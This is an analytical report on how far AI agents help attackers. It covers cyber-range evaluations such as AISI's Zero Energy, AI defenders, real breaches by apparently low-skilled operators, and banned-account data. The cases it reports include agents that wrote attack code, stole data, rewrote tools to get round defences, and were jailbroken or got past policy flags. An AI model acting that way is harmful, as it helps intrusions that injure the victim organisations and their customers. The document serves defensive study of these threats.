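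The 41% can't be compared directly with Incalmo's 37 out of 40, because the two studies scored success differently and used different models and frameworks. But it shows that a general agent could now do much of what had recently required purpose-built software. Without Incalmo, the quality of the model also mattered a great deal. A smaller model that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried as the attacker captured nothing on these networks.

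AISI has tracked a similar change on its own ranges. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, and Cooling Tower simulates one on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With the same computing budget, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps in the company network, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

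A tenfold larger budget increased progress by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular technical skill to provide it. Small sums of money can therefore replace some expertise. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI found that a range run with the larger budget cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. With open-weight models, which anyone can download, it cost about $46 (GLM-5.2) or $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro).

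The best run in AISI's comparison completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimates that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43% of the work. Counting steps can therefore make an unfinished attack look closer to success than it was.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that network. The failure therefore isn't good evidence that it handles industrial equipment badly.

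A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts per model are too few to rank models with results this close. If two models each had about a 45% chance of success per attempt, their totals would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

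### Zero Energy

AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's security design. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which suggests that its true success rate on this range is above about 78%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

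The median time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

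AISI gave the models only an objective. The models ran experiments to test their hypotheses about the protected systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Experts had done much of that work in advance for Incalmo. An expert-built layer no longer seems necessary, at least for the strongest models, although AISI thinks better scaffolding could improve the results.

The difference between the models was much smaller on individual tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on short exercises in attacking networks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. It would have been hard to predict from those scores alone that one model would always solve Zero Energy and the other never would.

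AISI's caveats are substantial. It had disabled the models' safeguards, so the public would not get the same help. An error in the range's router let the models reach protected internal systems without first compromising the outward-facing machines. One group of Windows protections was turned off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the security updates dated from before September 2026. The network was also small, with no real users, no old, half-forgotten systems and none of the cloud services that most organisations now depend on.

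Because of the router error, the result is weaker evidence about breaking in than about what happens afterwards. But the error can't easily explain the difference between the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. The NCSC considered the progress serious enough to write in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

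### Do passive targets make the results misleading?

A common objection to range results is that nobody fights back. The table shows how far it applies to each set of tests.

| Range | Endpoint defences | Response to an intrusion | Did alarms count against the attacker? | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incalmo's networks | Not modelled | None | No | Outside the network |
| The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | None | None | No | Network access provided |
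| Zero Energy | Running | Automatic protection only | Only if the software blocked something | Network access, but no user account |
| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, with defenders | Varied | AI defenders | Yes, the defender could react | Entry point provided |

Older emulation tools often needed someone to disable the antivirus software first. Two models succeeded on the Zero Energy range with its endpoint defences running, which weakens one of the main reasons for thinking that automated attacks work only on prepared machines. But the range had no security team, so there was no one to investigate alarms that a real company would have followed up.

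An agent that isn't penalized for setting off alarms has no reason to avoid them, so results from a range with no response to alarms don't show whether it could have. Irregular found little recent improvement in evading detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on tests of this skill and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, even though GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, did better at finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-6 Astra also had no successful attacks against Irregular's fully hardened targets. Its results on Zero Energy therefore don't show that it could take over any well-defended network.

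Speed matters more against active defenders. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance of noticing an attack in each hour. An attack that takes GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours would go unnoticed about 11% of the time, while one that takes GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours would go unnoticed about 45% of the time. On a simulated network with no active defenders, the newer model is only faster and cheaper. Against this team, it would also succeed four times as often, provided that it was no more likely to be noticed in any given hour.

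Some real targets are nearly as passive as a cyber range. A company whose security staff work from nine to five leaves its network unwatched for 16 hours every night, slightly longer than GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. Monitoring can also fail during the day. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), human testers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA gained control of the central account systems at two critical infrastructure organisations. Only one security team detected and contained the first intrusion.

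CISA's testers are experts, and an AI agent might be easier to notice. But *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got into real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. The objection is therefore strong for organisations that watch their networks closely and much weaker for the many that don't.

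### When an AI defends the network

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the objection directly by adding AI defenders to networks that their attacking agent had already beaten. The defenders worked at the same time as the attacker and could make machines' settings more secure, look for intruders and respond to what they found.

| Network | Without a defender | With the most successful defence reported |
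|---|---|---|
| Incalmo test network, 6 machines | All hidden tokens captured | None captured |
| Incalmo test network, 30 machines | All hidden tokens captured | None captured |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines compromised | None compromised |
| Company network exercise | 11 of 13 machines compromised | 45% fewer compromised, at a third of the speed |

These effects are large, but the defenders did more than catch the attacker. On Incalmo's test networks, the defenders spent the first few minutes strengthening the machines, which can remove the weaknesses an attack depends on. In the military exercise, protections already in place helped the defence hold. The tests therefore don't separate the benefit of a quick response from that of better settings, which any company could have without an AI defender.

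The defenders also made serious mistakes. On the company network, a smaller model detected the attacker ten times sooner than the larger one. But it then failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker compromised 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops security AI, and others work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the two professional exercises. Both firms could benefit from the conclusion that ranges need AI defenders, which is a reason to want an independent replication. The study does, however, report the defenders' failures as well as their successes.

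*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tests defenders against an older kind of attacker, the Swedish planner Lore, which uses no language model. Across 134 simulated attacks, the researchers scored each defender on the harm the attack did and the cost of the defender's own actions. The defender that limited the attacks most also had the highest action costs. A more cautious version got the best overall score, largely because its actions cost less.

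Real companies have the same problem, because disconnecting a machine to stop an intruder also stops the people who work on it. In two of the three arrangements that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried, AI defenders could change the settings of every machine on the network. Many companies would hesitate to give an AI that much control over systems they need every day.

Whether AI will help attackers or defenders more is still disputed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that better models strengthen both sides, so they need not give attackers an advantage. They cite an earlier study that pitted attacking agents against defending ones and found no significant difference in performance. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, disagrees. Martin reports his view that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that attacks will probably grow as automated defences struggle to keep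 up. Tests on ranges support the claim that AI defenders can work when they have enough control, but they can't settle Chismon's concern about whether organisations can use them that way.

### What a range result means for a novice

Range tests measure an agent's chance of success, but not how many novices could use it or what they would have achieved without it. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy, and no group of novices attempted the range with or without the models.

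AISI's estimates of human effort don't show how much a less-skilled attacker would gain from AI, because they concern how long an expert would need. They are also rough, since AISI has put the time for The Last Ones at both 14 and 20 hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mention a test on a university network of 8,000 machines in which an AI system outperformed nine of ten human participants, but this test didn't measure how much people would gain from using the system.

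The names of AISI's difficulty levels can cause a similar confusion. Its easiest tasks, called "technical non-expert", are for someone with some technical expertise but little knowledge of cybersecurity, such as a data analyst. A model that solves them can do what the analyst could already do. Success on the "expert" tasks is more relevant to uplift, because the analyst could not do them alone. Mythos Preview solved 73% of those in April 2026.

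The missing human baseline may not matter much for a network like Zero Energy. A novice is very unlikely to take it over with a search engine and free tools, so nearly every success with an agent would count as uplift. An expert team might eventually get in without AI, in which case much of its gain would be in time and money. The range results therefore suggest that novices could gain more than experts on such a target, if they could get the agent to work.

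AISI expects that larger budgets or a human steering the agent could improve range results, so these results aren't an upper limit on what the tools can do. A skilled person would probably steer better than a novice. But when an agent succeeds 12 times out of 12 on its own, expert guidance can hardly raise the success rate, though it can save time or money. On that network, a novice who could run the same agent would do nearly as well as an expert.

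The novice would also need a model that complies, and the public versions of the OpenAI models may refuse. Open-weight models refuse less often, but on AISI's ranges they trailed the leading closed models by about seven months, according to The Decoder. If that gap stays the same, an open-weight model could match the Zero Energy results around mid-2027.

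## Real intrusions by operators judged to have little skill

In 2026 several investigators obtained the working files of people who had used AI agents to break into real organisations. These people had to find their own victims, keep the agent going and make money from the results, none of which a cyber range tests. But the cases can only suggest how much the agent helped, because there was no comparison with similar people working without one.

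### Fourteen companies

In the first half of 2026, someone broke into a server and used it as a base for attacking companies. The server's owner copied the intruder's files before cleaning up and gave them to researchers at OALABS (Open Analysis). Their report, *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, describes break-ins at at least 14 companies and more than 1,000 sessions with AI agents, mostly Claude Code and occasionally OpenAI's Codex.

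The researchers judged the attacker's skill largely from what he typed. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes their description of "vague, low-skill prompts" that left Claude to work out the details. Claude looked for exposed services and likely weaknesses, wrote the attack code, checked that it had worked, and collected data and passwords. After each success, it drafted a report estimating the stolen data's value.

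The agents' safeguards seldom hindered him. In all those sessions, Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex recorded one, and he got past most of them. The agents objected mainly when he asked how to profit from the data.

He seems to have made no money from the intrusions. The logs contain no evidence that he sold anything or collected a ransom, and *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) reports that he tried and failed to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency. Claude's estimates of the data's value are therefore poor evidence of how much harm he did. The confirmed harm is the theft of data and passwords from the 14 companies and the takeover of servers along the way.

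He was also careless about hiding his identity. He asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which gave his full name, location and education, and later confirmed his home internet address to it. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

He may not have been a complete beginner, though. His copy of Claude Code had belonged to a software developer whose server he or someone else broke into on 2 February, and he had other stolen copies in archives. Claude had a part in that break-in too, so the break-in doesn't show what he could do alone. But copying agents from one server to another and running them remotely takes some practical knowledge. That probably puts him at "minimal" on the STIX scale of attacker skill, the level of a script kiddie, rather than "none".

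### BabidiGhost

A French-speaking criminal, whom the security company SOCRadar calls BabidiGhost, left a server's home directory open to the internet. It held the orders he had typed to his AI agent and about 10 gigabytes of stolen data. The agent was a version of the open-source agent Hermes, altered so that it rarely refused. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) summarises SOCRadar's first report, which covered nine days in November 2026.

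SOCRadar rated the attacker as low-skilled. He wrote in misspelled French and at one point couldn't find the files his AI agent had produced. The agent wrote the scanning tools, the attack code and the programs that copied data out. *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when a defence stopped the agent, it rewrote its tools without being told to.

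He still gave 1,801 orders in those nine days, or about 200 a day. The agent sent 5,779 requests to its language model, only about three for each order. He seems to have supplied persistence and many small decisions, while the agent supplied the technical knowledge. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, some of the most useful human decisions also amounted to telling an agent to keep looking.

The agent targeted more than 50 organisations and datasets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. SOCRadar examined 14 of them closely. The agent fully breached two, partly breached three, failed to breach four, and only gathered information at the other five. Its largest thefts were an insurer's customer database and archives from 13 Belgian municipalities. It got in only through known weaknesses, such as a data dashboard unpatched since 2023 or a weak administrator password.

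Ordinary precautions stopped it elsewhere. Eleven of its programs failed against logins that required a one-time code. It found 49 bank addresses but couldn't reach any of them, because the banks accepted connections only from approved locations. A cryptocurrency exchange withstood more than 180 attack scripts.

That first report understated the campaign. SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026), based on a later analysis of the server that ran the agent, reports that the agent took over 1,093 servers running Metabase dashboard software in four weeks. ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* (2026) lists other victims, including a United Nations office in Kenya, a Brazilian state court and a French local government body whose central account system the agent took over completely. SOCRadar again found no previously unknown flaws.

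Evidence from the second server also showed that the campaign continued after the model's provider revoked the agent's access on 14 November, which the first report had treated as the end. The operator was still giving orders on 25 November, so losing access delayed him by a few days at most.

It is harder to establish how much he earned than how far his attacks reached. The campaign delivered 7,647 emails demanding payment of a fake Belgian tax fine and captured at least seven payment cards, fewer than one for every 1,000 emails. Even if he earned little, the people whose bank details and social security numbers he stole may suffer fraud for years.

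Much of the expertise in this case came from other criminals. SOCRadar had reported in September that a skilled French-speaking group called BlackHatSect0r had the same modified agent. This looks like a criminal example of the shift in expertise from users to builders that Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues described, because BabidiGhost could use the builders' work without being able to reproduce it.

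### More than 100 companies' websites

Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used AI agents to break into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched the break-ins as they happened. The hacker was using Cairn, an open-source platform that coordinates several AI agents, and had left its control panel open to the internet.

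This person did much less than BabidiGhost. The full story, reprinted in Claims Journal as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), reports that the instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. From 25 September to mid-October, the agents attacked more than 1,200 sites, and a successful break-in typically took about 23 hours.

Press reports give two very different costs for the campaign. Reuters has Fagerland's estimate of $5,000 in model use, or about $50 per successful hack, while Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives about $5 per project. The figures agree if a "project" is one attempt on one site:

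- $5,000 ÷ 1,200 attempts ≈ $4 per attempt
- $5,000 ÷ 100 successes = $50 per success

The $50 figure better measures the cost of a break-in because it includes the roughly eleven failures for every success. BabidiGhost's recorded model bill was about $27, or less than three cents for each Metabase server. The costs differ mostly because his agent repeated the same attack on thousands of similar servers, while the Cairn agents studied each website separately. Neither figure includes the cost of servers or of the person's time.

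Reuters couldn't determine how much data the agents took. Deere had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support material. A company's public website is often separate from its internal network, so breaking into it may be only an early stage of a serious attack.

The published accounts of this case don't support counting it as another success for a novice, though the headlines could suggest that. The short instructions outlined the hacker's preferred ways of getting in, which a person without security knowledge would be unlikely to have. Fagerland called the work "not script kiddie stuff", but he was talking about a technique the agents had devised. His remark shows that the agents were capable, but not whether the person giving the orders was an expert or a beginner who had copied a few sentences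 from someone else.

Other people were using Cairn at the same time. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) identified more than 20 exposed control panels that were probably malicious. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports that at least three separate attackers were after lasting access or money. Of the attackers Fagerland watched, one stole a large amount of credit card data and another tried to have the agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

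### How often the attacks failed

Some of these accounts include the number of targets as well as the number of successes, which makes a rough success rate possible.

| Campaign | Targets | Successes | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BabidiGhost, Metabase servers | 19,979 | 1,093 | 5% |
| BabidiGhost, targets examined in depth | 14 | 2 fully, 3 partly | 14% fully, 36% at least partly |
| Chinese-speaking Cairn user | more than 1,200 | more than 100 | about 8% |
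| Fourteen-company case | unknown | at least 14 | unknown |

These rates aren't comparable as measures of skill, because a "success" ranges from control of one dashboard to the theft of an insurer's customer records. SOCRadar also chose which 14 targets to examine. But in the two large campaigns, more than nine attempts in ten failed, and both operators still had many victims because each attempt took so little effort.

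Amazon's threat intelligence team described the same pattern in February 2026. A Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group, had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, made by Fortinet, in more than 55 countries. The attacker got in through management pages that were open to the internet and protected only by weak passwords. Amazon found no sign that the attacker had exploited flaws in the devices.

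Amazon thought the attacker had limited technical ability and had used AI to reach a scale that would once have taken a larger, more skilled team. When the attacker met a well-defended network, they usually moved on to an easier one. Their attempts at anything beyond the simplest attack routes mostly failed.

Much the same happened to BabidiGhost nine months later, though he used a more autonomous tool. His agent kept trying for longer, with 180 scripts aimed at the cryptocurrency exchange, but it got no further there. In both campaigns, the precautions that worked were cheap and well known. A company that required a second login step and kept its management pages off the public internet would have avoided most of the damage these two attackers did.

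This may not last. GPT-6.2 Astra has since solved the Zero Energy range, which is much harder than anything BabidiGhost's agent is known to have done. He was using one of DeepSeek's cheaper models, so the failures in his campaign may reflect that model's limits more than what a novice could achieve with the best model, if the best model would comply.

### When skilled people direct the agent

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company has high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The attackers got into a small number of their targets.

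Claude also did most of the work in this campaign. Anthropic estimated its share at 80–90%, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. But those people had chosen the targets and built the software that divided an intrusion into tasks for Claude. They also had to deal with its errors, which included supposedly stolen passwords that didn't work and public information presented as a secret discovery.

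The spies may have typed far less than BabidiGhost did, so the share of the work an agent does is a bad guide to its operator's skill. Novices hand over work because they can't do it themselves, while experts do so to free their time for better uses. They differ in which decisions they keep. The spies chose valuable targets and designed a process for attacking them, while BabidiGhost mostly broke into whatever happened to be open.

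Another Anthropic case falls between the two. In a 2025 data-extortion campaign that potentially affected at least 17 organisations, the attacker gave Claude Code a written guide to their preferred methods. Anthropic describes the guide as only a statement of preferences, since Claude still decided how to get into networks, what to steal and how to frame the demands. But writing such a guide requires some knowledge of intrusion, however much of the work the attacker then delegates.

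Skilled attackers can still do things an agent can't. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an expert Chinese-speaking attacker who ran Hermes on a DeepSeek model, much as BabidiGhost did. The agent searched for targets, found attack tools and started attacks by itself, but the confirmed damage came from the attacker's manual work. BabidiGhost probably couldn't have taken over from the agent in this way.

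Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, reached a similar view from a larger collection of recovered prompt logs. It found that sophisticated attackers benefited most from AI, while less capable ones tended to get poor results. This is consistent with the cases of the two low-skilled men, because a tool can help experts most and still let some novices do serious harm.

### How investigators infer skill

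The logs in these cases are unusually good evidence of who did what. Investigators usually start from traces on the victim's machines, which make it hard to tell whether a person or a program chose a particular step. OALABS had the attacker's prompts, the tools the agent used and the model's written reasoning, so its researchers could base their statement that Claude wrote the attack code on direct records.

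Investigators have to infer an operator's skill, because logs don't record it. They look at how the person writes, what mistakes they make and what they ask for, but each of these clues could have a cause other than skill level.

Vague prompts and spelling errors are the weakest clues to an operator's skill. Someone who doesn't know how to examine a network will ask for it in a few words, but so will an expert who trusts the agent to do it properly. The instructions in the Cairn case were also very short, and nobody has concluded from this that whoever wrote them was a beginner. People who type quickly or in a second language make spelling errors however much they know about computers.

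Failures to protect one's own identity seem to be stronger evidence of inexperience, since experienced criminals have usually learned to avoid them. But an open server can't show that BabidiGhost was a novice, because paid security testers also appear to leave their control panels open to the internet. While looking for criminals' Cairn panels, NorForge found a considerable number that apparently belonged to legitimate red teams, which had exposed their clients' weaknesses in the same way.

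Better evidence of low skill comes from things the operator needed to do and couldn't. Two small examples are BabidiGhost's inability to find his own output files and the Addis Ababa man's dependence on Claude for every stage of the attack. Operators' corrections of the agent would be more informative still. If an operator never supplied a technical idea or noticed the agent's mistakes across 1,000 sessions, the case for low skill would be strong, but a handful of expert corrections would undermine it. Investigators with full logs could count these corrections, much as researchers in the human trials counted completed steps.

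SOCRadar's first report called BabidiGhost low-skilled, but its second, a week later, rated him "low-to-moderate". By then it had found that he controlled a hijacked server in mid-October and had run at least 15 other servers to store data, direct the attack and host copies of his agent. Some of this may have been the agent's work. Still, even detailed logs can give a misleading impression of an attacker if they cover only nine days.

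The quality of an attack is no longer a good guide to the attacker either. Anthropic (2026) writes that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", after finding that individuals and a state spy had each run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Schneier's distinction between skill and ability applies here, because an investigator sees what the attacker got done and has to guess what the attacker knew.

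### Who gets caught

Both low-skilled men became known through their own mistakes. One ran his agents on a stranger's server, where the owner could copy everything, and the other left his files open to the internet. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the logs in Talos's collection had also been exposed online by accident, by hackers of all skill levels.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people attack companies with AI agents, and 100 of them are careless beginners. If 30% of the beginners expose their files but only 1% of the others do, investigators will find 30 beginners and 9 others. Beginners would make up 77% of the known cases but only 10% of the attackers. The true exposure rates are unknown, so a count of such cases can't show what proportion of AI-assisted attackers are unskilled.

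Unsuccessful beginners are missing for a different reason. In both cases the operator had left the files on hijacked servers, and a novice whose agent never broke into anything would have had no such server to leave them on. There might be ten or a thousand failures for every success like BabidiGhost's, so the two cases show that some novices can make an agent work, but not how many can.

The opinion article *Mythos Buster*, from flyingpenguin, argues that the Addis Ababa man could have done the same with an open-weight model on his own hardware and left no logs. The claim about logs is overstated, because agent software commonly keeps session records on the machine where it runs, whichever model it uses. OALABS recovered those records in this case. A local model would remove the provider's copy of the conversations and the provider's ability to cut the user off. AI companies' reports of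 misuse will therefore tend to miss attackers who run their own models.

Most of the organisations that investigate these cases also have something to gain from them. SOCRadar sells threat monitoring and NorForge sells AI security, so alarming stories about AI attackers are good for their business. Anthropic's incentives are more mixed, because a report that Claude carried out most of a spying campaign makes the product look dangerous as well as powerful, and makes the company look vigilant for having caught it. Sceptics can have a stake too. *Mythos Buster* repeats an argument that, by its own count, its author had already made in 21 posts.

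These interests are a reason to prefer claims that someone else has checked. The Cairn case is the best checked, because Reuters independently reviewed the hacker's activity, identified the victims and got several of them to confirm an incident. SOCRadar found that BabidiGhost's agent had invented results at least once, so it counted only the damage for which it had other evidence. OALABS used Claude to build the program that sorted its 1,000 sessions, which was probably unavoidable at that scale but could have introduced errors.

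### What they could have done without an agent

Estimating uplift in these cases requires guessing what the attacker would otherwise have done. The weaknesses exploited can help with that guess. BabidiGhost's agent broke into the insurer through a three-year-old flaw, and a free toolkit already included working attack code for it. A script kiddie could plausibly have exploited the same flaw without the agent.

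The agent probably mattered more after the break-in. Inside the insurer's system, it found the passwords to a database, copied the contents and arranged to get back in if someone removed its program. A person who can't find his own output files is unlikely to have done this with a downloaded tool and a tutorial. The agent also kept writing new code as it moved between very different victims. For BabidiGhost, some of the uplift was in capability, mostly in these later stages.

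The number of victims reflects a gain in throughput. Criminals have long used simple programs to attack thousands of identical servers, so an unaided script kiddie with the right program might also have taken over many Metabase dashboards. The Cairn campaign is harder to explain that way, because even an expert couldn't have done it alone in the same time. A hundred successful break-ins at 23 hours each come to 2,300 hours of work, more than a full-time employee does in a year. The agents did it in about three weeks, while also failing at more than a thousand other sites.

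As in the experiments, the size of the gain depends on the baseline. The man in Addis Ababa seems to have gained a great deal from Claude compared with using a search engine and free attack tools, but he may have gained little compared with using other AI models. OALABS notes that the models he used were at least one generation old and thinks less restrictive ones, such as the Chinese model Kimi, could probably have done the same work. BabidiGhost's results with DeepSeek make this more believable. If so, stricter safeguards on one company's agent might have slowed the man in Addis Ababa without changing the outcome.

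Records of what either man attempted before he had an agent would be better evidence about uplift than more detail about what he did with one. Criminals often keep the same aliases for years, so investigators may find such records on old forums or servers. It would be strong evidence that the agent made the difference if he had tried for years to break into companies and started succeeding in the month he got it. If he had already been taking over servers with other people's scripts, most of the gain would be in speed and scale.

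## Patterns across banned accounts, incident reports and criminal forums

Individual cases can show that some people with little skill have used AI agents to break into companies. If these tools help novices in general, records that cover many attackers should also show more attackers than before, or less-skilled attackers carrying out attacks that once required a skilled one. Official incident counts help mainly with measuring the number of attackers, and AI companies' files on banned accounts help mainly with assessing what less-skilled attackers can do. Criminal forums are also useful because their members discuss which tools work for them.

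### 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found them. The study left out other accounts banned in that period because there wasn't enough detail about what the person had done.

The researchers summarised each account's activity, picked out the techniques and matched them to the version of ATT&CK that still had 14 tactics. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques, with at least one in every tactic.

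| What the person used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---:|
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a machine | 55.9% |
| Impairing defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to write code. Far fewer used it to decide what to do next inside someone else's network, which is what an attack planner does. Only 54 accounts used it for lateral movement, so the study has much more evidence about AI-written tools than about AI-planned intrusions.

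Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up ratings of the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Over the same period, the use of AI to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. The researchers think low- and mid-skilled attackers were increasingly using models during live operations as well as in preparation.

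If the accounts divided roughly evenly between the two halves, an increase of 23 percentage points would almost never happen by chance. But the score doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't subtract what the attacker could have done without Claude. A competent programmer who saves an afternoon on malware can score well above zero. The researchers point out that an inexperienced user who produces a dangerous program by accident and never attacks anyone can too. They designed the score to show which cases deserve defenders' attention, and they say it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

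### Why counting techniques no longer separates skill levels

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least-skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. In this dataset, the number of techniques therefore hardly indicated an attacker's skill, although threat analysts have often treated it as a sign of skill.

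Attackers used to have to learn each technique, or at least find a tool for it and learn to run it, so a long list of techniques suggested years of practice or a team of specialists. A language model has already learned most of the catalogue. When a novice asks it for a program that steals passwords and avoids notice, the reply may draw on several techniques the novice has never heard of. The number of techniques then reflects what the novice asked for and what the model included. Guru and colleagues remark that using 16 techniques might have suggested a mature, well-resourced operation five years ago, but they give no figures from that time for comparison.

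The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 shows the same problem. It received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. The spies stood out because of the software they had built around Claude, and ATT&CK has no entry for that software.

Other attributes were also only weakly correlated with risk. The correlation between an attacker's technical sophistication and the rest of their risk score was 0.28, so differences in one account for about 8% of the differences in the other. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27.

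The study doesn't show that skill has stopped mattering. It counts only the techniques for which people used Claude, and an expert may do the rest by hand. Dropping accounts with too little detail probably removed many that used only a few techniques, which would narrow the gap between the groups. Anthropic also estimated each person's skill from their activity, and errors in those estimates pull a correlation towards zero. Both correlations are positive, so they don't contradict Cisco Talos's view that sophisticated attackers benefit most from AI.

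The 16 techniques show that the least-skilled attackers asked for help with a wide range of hostile activity and in many cases got it. A count of techniques can't establish whether that help worked on a real target.

### The effect of selecting by bans

The higher-risk share of banned accounts can rise even if the attackers don't change. Suppose that 1,000 people misuse a model in each half of a year, and 300 of them are higher-risk. In the first half, the company catches and documents 40% of both groups, or 120 higher-risk accounts and 280 others. In the second half, it gets better at detecting dangerous activity and catches 80% of the higher-risk group but still 40% of the rest, or 240 higher-risk accounts and 280 others. The higher-risk share has risen from 30% to 46%.

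Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to their result. It could explain the whole rise only if the chance of catching and documenting a higher-risk account had grown about 2.5 times relative to the chance for a lower-risk one. That would be a big change between two halves of one year, so some of the rise is probably real. But a real rise in the score could still come from Claude becoming more capable and contributing more to what its users were already trying to do.

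The requirement for detail also filters the cases. An agent that runs commands leaves a fuller record than a chatbot that answers a few questions. In the study, 80% of the people had used Claude Code. If more of them moved from chat to agents during the year, investigators would have found more documented activity inside networks partly because the records were more detailed.

An account may not correspond to one person, because someone who loses an account can open another and a group can share one. The data also come from a single company, so they leave out anyone who switched to an open-weight model. Novices are probably easier to catch, but they may also give up sooner after a refusal, so the sample could contain too many or too few of them.

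### The "marked rise" since September

A recent British warning is largely about the attackers missing from Anthropic's data. In the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, three of the agency's staff reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. They blamed "agentic offensive frameworks", software built for red teams that attackers were now using without permission. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) quotes them as saying that attackers combined these frameworks with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The results ranged from outages to compromised systems.

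This is close to what critics of automated emulation tools feared. The framework that has received the most attention is Artex. The NCSC named five others, including Cairn, the platform used in the break-ins at more than 100 companies' websites.

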